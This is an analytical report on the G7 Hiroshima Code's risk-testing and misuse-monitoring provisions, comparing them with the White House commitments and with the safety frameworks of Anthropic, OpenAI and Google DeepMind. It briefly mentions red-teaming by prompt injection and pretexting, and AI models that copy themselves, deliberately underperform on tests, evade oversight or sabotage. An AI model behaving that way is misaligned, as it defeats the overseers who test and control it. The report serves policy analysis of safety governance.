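# Risk identification, mitigation and misuse monitoring in the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for AI developers

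## What is the G7 Code, and what do its first two actions ask of developers?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), published on 30 October 2023, lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. According to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), the governments behind it are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, together with the EU.

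The work had started five months earlier, in May 2023, when the G7 leaders met at Hiroshima and called for what became the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a group of countries that support it, the process aimed to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The resulting policy framework has four parts, according to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023): an analysis of priority risks, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, the Code, and joint projects.

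Action 1 of the Code concerns risks across the AI lifecycle (the design, development, deployment and use of a system). Action 2 concerns vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The other nine actions cover public reporting, information sharing, governance policies, security, marking of AI-generated content, safety research, socially useful applications, technical standards, and data handling.

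The Code has no legal force. In the preamble, the G7 calls it "voluntary guidance" and asks organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It contains no penalties and no procedure for signing, and the only "must" in the text applies to states, which must respect international human rights law. The Code is meant for companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies that develop "advanced AI systems". That term includes the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generative systems, but the G7 did not specify how large or capable a system must be to count as advanced.

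On the day the Code was published, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to applying it. Few formally did so at first. Pistillo and Stix (2024) noted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that the companies behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, had not explicitly endorsed or signed the Code.

The G7 also called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary, a promise the leaders repeated in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). As of early December 2026, the G7 has published no revised text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that supports the G7's work on AI. On 23 November 2026 its *Inside AI risk management* still listed eleven actions and linked to the 2023 document. However, in May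 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version 2.0 of the reporting framework, a questionnaire dating from February 2025 in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) commended that revision in their declaration of 29 May 2026 and mentioned no change to the Code itself.

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 and discussed how providers of frontier models could identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle, before and during deployment, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). This is almost the same wording as Action 1. But the chair's statement also mentioned unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, which is not on the Code's list of risks, although self-replication is close.

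### Action 1: testing, mitigation and records

The G7 asks developers in the headline of Action 1 to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before and during deployment. The paragraphs under the headline break this into testing, mitigation and record-keeping.

Developers should test their systems with a combination of methods, both internally and through independent external testing. The only method the G7 names is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm so that the developer can fix the weakness. A red-teamer might pose as a chemistry student to get instructions for a nerve agent, or hide commands in a web page that an AI agent will read.

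A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of questions, so people can compare the results. Red-teamers look for failures that the question writers didn't think of, but their results depend on their skill and time, and finding no failures is only weak evidence that there are none. This is a good reason to ask for a combination of methods. There are also good reasons to use outside testers. The staff who built a system are likely to miss the same problems when they test it, they may have a launch date to meet, and the company may not employ anyone who knows how to culture a pathogen. The G7 does not specify what makes an external tester independent, such as who pays, how much access the tester gets, or whether the tester may publish.

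Under the Code, developers should test their systems at several checkpoints in the lifecycle, especially before deployment and placement on the market. One test is rarely enough because the system keeps changing. A model poses different risks after its main training run, after its developer has taught it to refuse harmful requests, and once it can browse the web and run code. The emphasis on testing before release makes sense because the developer can still hold the system back at that point. Once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

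However, a developer that finds something alarming before release does not have to tell anyone outside the company at that point. Information sharing falls under Action 4, which sets no deadline. Pistillo and Stix compared the Code with the 2023 White House commitments, a Canadian voluntary code and the OECD's AI principles, and found that none of them required developers to share information on dangerous capabilities before deployment.

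The G7 says the tests should take place in secure environments but doesn't explain why. There are two plausible reasons. A successful test for a dangerous ability produces dangerous material, such as a working program for breaking into a network. Also, a system that can act on live computers may do real damage if the test goes wrong.

Developers should mitigate the risks that testing finds so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", whether accidental or intentional. Like similar standards in product safety law, this reasonableness standard allows some remaining risk. The G7 prescribes no particular remedies. A developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict access to vetted users, or delay the release. Developers should work out remedies with others across sectors, especially for systemic risks.

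The G7 makes a stronger demand in the preamble, where it tells organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and calls such uses "not acceptable". This is the closest the Code comes to a rule for stopping development or deployment, but it includes no test for when a risk is substantial.

Finally, Action 1 says developers "should seek to enable traceability" for the datasets, processes and decisions that went into a system. If a tester finds that a model recites private medical records, for example, traceability lets the developer find out which dataset contained them, who approved it, and which other models were trained on it. Developers should also document their testing and mitigation measures and keep the technical documentation up to date. Action 1 doesn't require them to publish any of this, but Action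 3 asks for transparency reports on significant new releases, including details of evaluations and the results of red-teaming.

### The seven risks

When organisations design their tests, they "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". Seven entries follow.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A system might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using such weapons, including for non-state actors, e.g. by guiding a small group through laboratory work that used to take years of training.
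- Offensive cyber capabilities. A system might help someone to find flaws in software, exploit them, or run an attack. The G7 adds that the same abilities can be useful for defence and may belong in a system, since a model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the owner.
- Risks to health and safety. Here the concern is what happens when a system interacts with other systems and uses tools. The examples are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure, which would include power and water supply.
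- Self-replication. A model that copied itself to other computers could keep running after its developer had shut down the original. The same entry covers models that train other models, where a flaw might pass from one model to the next with little human checking.
- Societal risks, and risks to individuals and communities. The G7 mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and violations of the law, including the law on privacy and data protection. A recruitment tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group would fall under this entry.
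- Threats to democratic values and human rights. The examples are disinformation and harm to privacy, which therefore appears twice in the list.
- Chain reactions. One event sets off others until the damage reaches up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The G7 offers no illustration. One might be an error in a widely used model that leads many banks' trading systems to sell at the same moment.

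The entry on chain reactions differs from the others because it describes how far a harm spreads without specifying its cause. A cyberattack or a power grid failure could start one.

Testers can check for some of the listed risks in a laboratory before release, such as whether a model can write an attack program or copy its own weights. Disinformation and discrimination depend much more on who uses a system, on whom, and for what. Developers can and should test for them in advance, but much of the evidence will only appear once the public uses the system.

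### Action 2: after release

In Action 2, which covers that later period, the G7 asks organisations to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate", incidents and patterns of misuse. It does not define these terms, but their ordinary meanings are distinct. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as a wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. A pattern of misuse is repeated misuse, such as a cluster of accounts using a model for months to write fraudulent emails. Each email may look harmless on its own, so the developer has to look across many conversations to detect the pattern.

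The central request is that developers monitor for all of these and for emerging risks, and act on what they find. How much a developer can see depends on how it releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can examine the traffic, whereas one that publishes the weights cannot see what people do with them on their own machines and must rely on outside reports. The Code does not distinguish between the two cases. Examining traffic also means reading what users type, or having software read it. The Code touches on this only under Action 5, which says organisations should disclose, where appropriate, privacy policies that cover user prompts.

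According to the same sentence, organisations should also "use" AI systems "as intended". This applies to whoever operates a system, so it is a little odd in a code for developers, although many developers are also operators.

Because no company will find every flaw itself, the G7 encourages developers to consider making it easier for third parties and users to find and report problems, for example through bounty systems, contests or prizes. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a weakness. Security teams used bounties for ordinary software long before they applied them to AI. Bounties are meant to encourage responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and allows time for a repair before making the weakness public. A contest concentrates the same effort into a few days or weeks and can focus on one suspected weakness.

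Organisations are "further encouraged" to keep appropriate documentation of reported incidents and to work with others to mitigate the risks they identify. These records let a developer see when several complaints describe the same fault. They cover only incidents that someone reported, so their value depends on how easily people can report them. The final request is therefore that channels for reporting vulnerabilities be accessible, where appropriate, to "a diverse set of stakeholders". A form that only a professional security researcher could fill in would be inadequate, since a patient or a nurse is likely to be the first to notice that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

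The verbs weaken as Action 2 goes on. Organisations "should" monitor and respond, but they are only "encouraged to consider" a bounty.

### The White House list behind the Code

Much of this wording had appeared three months earlier in a set of AI safeguards agreed to by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration announced the agreement on 21 July 2023 (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments, and its introduction includes a plan to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

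The Code refers to the G7's own guiding principles and the OECD's AI principles, but does not credit the White House commitments. A comparison of the two risk lists nonetheless leaves little doubt that the G7 started from the American one. The first White House commitment is to internal and external red-teaming, with attention to five areas.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 |
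|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Adds nuclear risks and mentions non-state actors |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a note on defensive uses | Almost the same words, now under the label "offensive" |
| Tools and physical systems | System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Moves these under health and safety, and adds critical infrastructure |
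| Self-replication | Models that make copies of themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds violations of law, including on privacy and data protection |
| Democracy and human rights | No entry | New entry, with disinformation and privacy as examples |
| Chain reactions | No entry | New entry |

The Code repeats word for word the remark that cyber capabilities may have useful defensive applications. Its weapons entry also copies the phrase "development, design, acquisition, or use" but omits the comma after "design".

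The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and models that train other models to the part of the list about severe dangers. (The G7 ministers' declaration of May 2026 left out nuclear capabilities and mentioned only chemical, biological and radiological ones.) It also added human rights, disinformation and data protection to the part about harm to people and institutions. The American commitments had included privacy under research on societal risks, outside the list for red-teaming, and the G7 made it something to test for by moving it into Action 1.

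The G7 Code also differs from the White House commitments in scope and timing. The White House limited its commitments on particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, naming GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as the measure, so they covered no model available to the public in July 2023. When eight more companies joined in September, the administration changed the measure to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The G7 dropped these comparisons and used the looser phrase "most advanced AI systems". It also asked for more frequent testing, with Action 1 calling for checks at several points in the lifecycle, whereas the American companies had promised a red-teaming regime for major public releases of new models.

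Action 2 builds on the narrower fourth commitment in the White House text, in which companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses in the models within scope, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. The G7 Code keeps the three incentives but asks organisations only to consider them. It adds a broader request to monitor for incidents and misuse and to keep records, for which the White House text has no separate commitment.

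The word "commit" in Action 1 comes from the American companies' text, where it fitted because the companies had agreed to that text. They undertook to give the listed risks "significant attention". Action 1 says that "organizations commit" to devote attention to them "as appropriate", although the Code names no organisation that has made the commitment.

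## Are the provisions too vague to show that a developer has broken them?

The provisions are mostly too vague to show that a developer has broken them. An observer could show that a developer had skipped a step in Actions 1 and 2 altogether, such as outside testing, but would struggle to show that it had done a step badly or done too little. Because the Code has no penalties, "breaking" it here means not doing what the G7 asks.

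### The qualifying words

Under Action 1, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", a phrase the G7 does not define. Courts use similar words in negligence cases, where each judgment helps clarify what counts as reasonable. Nobody decides cases under the Code, so the phrase cannot gain a settled meaning that way. Also under Action 1, testing and mitigation should "for example, seek to ensure" that systems are safe, so a developer that tried and failed has arguably still done what the G7 asked.

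Developers need to attend to the seven listed risks only "as appropriate". The G7 does not explain what makes attention appropriate, so a developer that ignored self-replication could say it had judged the risk too remote. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised to give significant attention to each risk "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is more useful because outsiders can check it to some extent, since they can usually find out whether a model writes code or controls other software.

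In the headline of Action 2, "where appropriate" applies to incidents and patterns of misuse but not to vulnerabilities. On a literal reading, a developer should always look for vulnerabilities and fix them, but may decide that looking for misuse is not appropriate. The paragraph under the headline is less clear, because the words "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk" come before the requests to use systems as intended and to monitor them, and may limit both. If they do, a developer could treat even monitoring for vulnerabilities as optional when it thinks the risk is low.

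The G7 asks organisations to follow all eleven actions in proportion to the risks. Shortly after the code was published, the law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that it gives no method for assessing risks or sorting them into tiers. The code also sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back, although some companies' own policies set capability thresholds for this. It sets no minimum number of testers or testing hours, and no deadline for fixing a fault. The G7 names nobody to judge these matters, so each developer decides for itself.

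The words "organizations commit" raise a separate problem, because anyone accusing a company of breaking the Code must first show that the company accepted it. This is harder than with the White House text because the Code has no signature procedure. A public statement might be enough. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) quotes a November 2023 statement in which Anthropic supported the Code and said it "will inform our development and deployment practices". But a company can let a document inform its practices without promising to follow it.

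The firmest passage is the preamble's rule against systems that pose substantial risks, facilitate terrorism or promote criminal misuse. The G7 writes "should not" there, without adding "as appropriate" or "for example". However, it does not explain how a "substantial" risk differs from an "unreasonable" one, the term used in Action 1. If a developer thought a substantial risk was reasonable because the model had large benefits, releasing the model would satisfy Action 1 but violate the preamble.

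### An invented case

Suppose a company's own staff test a new model for three days before launch and find that it gives serious help to people who want to build a biological weapon. The company adds a filter to block requests for such help, tries it on a few examples, and releases the model. Two weeks later, outside researchers report that the filter often fails. The company takes another four months to repair it.

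Testing for only three days is not a breach, because the G7 sets no minimum duration. Using no outside testers probably is a breach, because Action 1 includes "independent external testing", though the company could have met this request by hiring one consultant for an afternoon. The company may also have fallen short of testing at "several checkpoints", because it tested once before adding the filter and once after, and "several" usually means more than two.

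The company paid attention to weapons risks, as Action 1 calls for. It is more debatable whether the filter counts as "appropriate mitigation". A critic would say such a serious danger needed a better filter, or at least more testing of this one. The company would reply that the filter worked when its staff tried it. Neither side is likely to win this argument without an agreed standard for how well a filter should work.

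Most people would object mainly to the release. A critic could cite the preamble against it, since a model that helps people build weapons could facilitate terrorism. But to prove a substantial risk, the critic would need to know how much the model adds to what people can already find elsewhere, and how often the filter fails. The company holds most of that information, although its transparency report under Action 3 might reveal some of it.

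A filter that fails is a vulnerability, so after release the company cannot rely on the "where appropriate" in the headline of Action 2. If it had ignored the reports, the breach would be clear. But it eventually repaired the filter, and the G7 asks only for "appropriate action". Four months looks far too long for a weapons risk, but the critic cannot point to a missed deadline. The company also offered no bug bounty, but that is not a breach because the G7 only encourages developers to consider one.

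The lack of outside testers is therefore the easiest failing to prove, although releasing the model and leaving the filter broken put people in more danger.

### Criticism and defence of the wording

Sanchez-Graells noticed that both the EU and the UK had endorsed the Code, although the EU was finishing a detailed law on AI and the UK was pursuing deregulation. If governments with such different policies can support the same text, it probably does not rule out much. Sanchez-Graells concluded that the Code needed "significant further concretisation" to be meaningful in practice. He thought the more specific parts, including the list of risks in Action 1, were the most valuable. He also feared that industry-led technical standards would settle the details if governments did not.

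One reply is that the G7 wanted a text that different legal systems could all adopt. In the preamble it accepts that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) develop this defence in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, which compares the Code with policies in Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US and finds considerable overlap. They also argue that a voluntary text can have practical effects, because companies may follow it in anticipation of regulation, businesses can refer to it in contracts, courts can take it into account in liability cases, and governments can write it into law. Governments have borrowed from voluntary texts before. For example, the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

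In the invented case, a customer whose contract required the company to follow the Code could sue over the four-month delay, and a court would decide whether the company had complied. But the court would have to work out what "appropriate action" meant, with little guidance from the G7.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa also find the present wording inadequate, writing that the Code lacks "the material specificity to provide truly effective guidance for practical implementation". They propose a glossary, clearer criteria for which systems count as advanced (e.g. computing power or the size of the training data), categories of systems by potential harm, certification of high-risk systems, and repeated audits. Some of these would help in the invented case. The G7 could set a minimum amount of testing for each risk category, and an auditor could judge whether the filter was good enough.

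Christodorescu and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, take a more favourable view in their summary of a workshop the company co-organised in October 2023. They think the Code stands out from many AI principles because it is relatively specific about who is responsible and what they should do. The comparison is reasonable, since Action 2 tells developers to monitor their systems after release, while a principle such as "AI should be fair" doesn't specify who should do what. But the G7 can specify who should act without specifying how much action is enough.

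This is a problem for developers too, because a company that wants to comply cannot tell when it has succeeded. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson made a similar point in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a March 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The paper called the eleven principles "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without further specification. The Japanese government, which had chaired the G7 when it drew up the Code, funded the paper, so it is unlikely to be hostile to the Code.

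The other common reply to the charge of vagueness is that the G7 could make the text precise later. Allen and Adamson hoped it would, and urged it to work out the details by February 2025, when they expected the EU to need a draft of its codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. The G7 had an incentive to do so, because members of the European Parliament had told CSIS they wanted a more developed version of the Code, so that the EU could presume that companies following it also met the EU's own codes.

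The G7 missed that date and has not revised the Code since. It still could, but after three years the promise of a more precise Code is less convincing than it was in 2023.

### Turning similar commitments into a score

Researchers can also supply the missing precision, as Wang and colleagues tried to do with the White House commitments, from which the G7 took much of Actions 1 and 2. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text, and wrote criteria for a yes. For external red-teaming, for example, they looked for a structured exercise devoted to that purpose and a description of what the outside testers did, and they did not count bug bounties. They then scored 16 companies using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

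Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 combinations (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes/no questions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreements.

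The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had only joined in July 2024, came last with 13.3%. The companies scored poorly on the commitments closest to Actions 1 and 2, averaging 35% for red-teaming and 34% for bounties and similar schemes, where eight of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for red-teaming all the listed risks.

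Researchers can evidently still measure conduct against vaguely worded provisions. Wang and colleagues published their criteria and reasons, so readers can see why Salesforce got no credit for a bug bounty programme that it had presented as meeting its commitment. Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Readers can also dispute individual scores. Amazon got no credit for covering all the listed risks because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic that credit, citing national security, CBRN risks, and trust and safety but not self-replication, although they note elsewhere that Anthropic had reported evaluations of autonomous replication.

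However, a low score does not prove a breach. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish such evidence. The companies also agreed to the White House text, not to the researchers' criteria, so Salesforce could answer that it reads the text differently. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether such general commitments are meaningful. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

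Scoring companies on the G7 Code would be harder. The scorer would first have to decide which companies to include, because the Code has no signatories, and then interpret "as appropriate". Wang and colleagues required companies to cover every listed risk, even though the September 2023 text limits the requirement to relevant risks. A company could object to that approach much more easily under the Code, by answering that some of the seven risks were not appropriate for its model.

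Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty when a commitment did not apply to a company, and gave full marks. Anthropic, for example, got all the points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it produced neither. The average for that commitment was 92%, compared with 84% among the companies whose models did generate audio or images. Scorers of the Code would face this kind of choice in almost every clause. The G7 or the OECD could settle many of these questions without changing the Code by publishing official criteria, which companies would find harder to dismiss than a researcher's.

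## How do the provisions compare with the leading AI companies' own safety frameworks?

The leading companies' frameworks are more specific than Actions 1 and 2 about a few extreme dangers, but they leave out much of what the G7 lists. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks from its most capable models and respond to them. Anthropic first published its policy on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy.

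Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but was still rating models under it in September.

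### How a capability threshold works

All three companies use capability thresholds, which the Code lacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, defines these as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A threshold therefore needs a description of the ability, a way to tell whether a model has it, and a response if it does.

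One of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. For models that cross it, Anthropic promises to maintain protections including classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security against theft of the model's weights. It also says a developer should make a strong case that people cannot reliably get round the safeguards. A critic of the leaky filter in the invented case could have cited this standard, because a company that had tried its filter on a few examples could hardly meet it.

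The companies' frameworks are least specific about testing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, saying they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It now says it cannot give highly specific detail beforehand on which evaluations will show whether a model has a given capability. OpenAI's framework doesn't detail its capability tests either, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Outsiders can therefore find out which capabilities would trigger a response, but not which test results would show that a model has them.

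### The three frameworks and the Code

Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Some of its entries in the table come from version 3.0 (September 2025), as marked.

| | The Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks included | Seven entries, from weapons to bias and disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, misalignment together with AI research |
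| Thresholds | None | Four | "High" and "Critical" | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in certain domains |
| Conditions for stopping | Preamble rules out "substantial" risks, with no test | Promises delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; would "strongly consider" a pause in others | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Internal approval of a safety case before release (3.0) |
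| Outside testing | "Independent external testing", undefined | "As appropriate"; outside review of risk reports compulsory only in some cases | If OpenAI thinks it necessary and good testers are available | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a separate trust | Company leadership, with an advisory group; the board can reverse decisions | An "appropriate governance function" (3.0) |
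| Monitoring after release | Vulnerabilities, incidents, misuse and emerging risks | Threat intelligence and bounties for weapons risks; a risk report every three to six months | Separate investigations for influence operations | Safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring (3.0) |

The frameworks are most precise about AI that does AI research, where the G7 mentions only models that train other models. Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles its previous pace, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. At double the pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in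 a normal year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in a doubled one. Even so, Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The advantage is less even on weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber capabilities, which the G7 lists by name, and its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has a cyber category but treats nuclear and radiological risks as research areas, for which it is still developing tests. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had CBRN and cyber thresholds, though Stelling and colleagues found them less precisely defined than in the previous version.

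The Code covers harm to individuals and society much more broadly than the companies' frameworks do. None of the three companies sets a threshold for discrimination or invasion of privacy. Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" domain comes closest to the Code's entry on disinformation and democracy, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately keep their frameworks narrow. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it handles other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The risk that a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants would probably fail the last two conditions, because employers discriminated long before they had such tools and the harm is gradual.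 That harm may still be large, and Action 1 asks developers to attend to it.

### Self-replication

The G7 lists self-replication among the severe dangers, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for it. Anthropic had one for autonomous replication and adaptation until October 2024, when it turned it into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing without automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify the next level of protection. Version 3.4 of its framework has four thresholds and no such checkpoint. The closest threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, covers sabotage by AI that an organisation relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets.

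OpenAI lists autonomous replication among its research areas, alongside models that deliberately underperform in tests. It is working on tests and on explaining how harm could occur, but a model's ability to copy itself would not trigger the safeguards that follow a High rating.

The domains in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did not explicitly include self-replication, but they covered instrumental reasoning (a model's ability to work out steps that would serve its goals, such as evading oversight). Version 3.1 merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, where self-replication would fit most naturally.

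A company could therefore comply fully with its own framework without ever testing whether a model can copy itself. Under Action 1, it would at least have to argue that such a test was not "appropriate".

### Who does the work of Action 2?

The companies do much of what the G7 describes in Action 2 under policies outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do, and to its research on societal impacts. OpenAI relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products.

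In one example of those investigations, OpenAI said on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record described the campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

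This is the kind of misuse pattern Action 2 is about, and it is also a threat to democratic values, a risk the G7 lists but OpenAI's tracked categories leave out. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would underestimate what OpenAI does after release. However, work done outside a framework isn't subject to its thresholds or decision procedures, and outsiders have no comparable standard for judging whether the company looked hard enough or acted soon enough.

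### The cyber case

OpenAI's Astra model provided a practical test in 2026 of how the company's Preparedness Framework differs from Action 1. Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, when only its own staff and systems can access the model.

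On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The company said that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same rating.

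*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides outside support for both ratings. Both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with their safeguards off and no active defenders, so the result is evidence of what the models can do, but only weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with them.

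Action 1 would have required much less. OpenAI would have been expected to pay attention to offensive cyber capabilities "as appropriate", test at several checkpoints, bring in outside testers, keep records, and reduce the risk until it was no longer "unreasonable". These expectations stay the same when a model becomes able to break into well-defended systems. In August, OpenAI also gave notice before release, which Action 1 would not have required.

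But the framework was weaker than its definitions suggest. OpenAI had defined Critical, but the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified", according to the forum post on version 2. As a stopgap, version 2 called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached the threshold, the company started rewriting the framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which is a substantial overhead for a company to accept voluntarily. Still, OpenAI was writing the rules for Critical models while already developing one, and it had an obvious commercial interest in rules that would let it release that model.

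By November, OpenAI had described its safeguards more fully. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. This is closer to the lifecycle approach in Action 1 than a single check before launch would be.

### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, then all at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They read only the frameworks, scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and marked down phrases such as "may consider".

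The companies' median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Median scores for the four groups of criteria ranged from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for treating them. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new provisions.

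The Code at least addresses some of the gaps in the companies' frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%, whereas under Action 2 developers should monitor for emerging risks. The Code shares other gaps. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" are as hard to check as the G7's "unreasonable".

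Low marks against an aviation standard are not surprising in a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They scored what companies had written down, so a company with good practices but a short policy would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced, and the study predates version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

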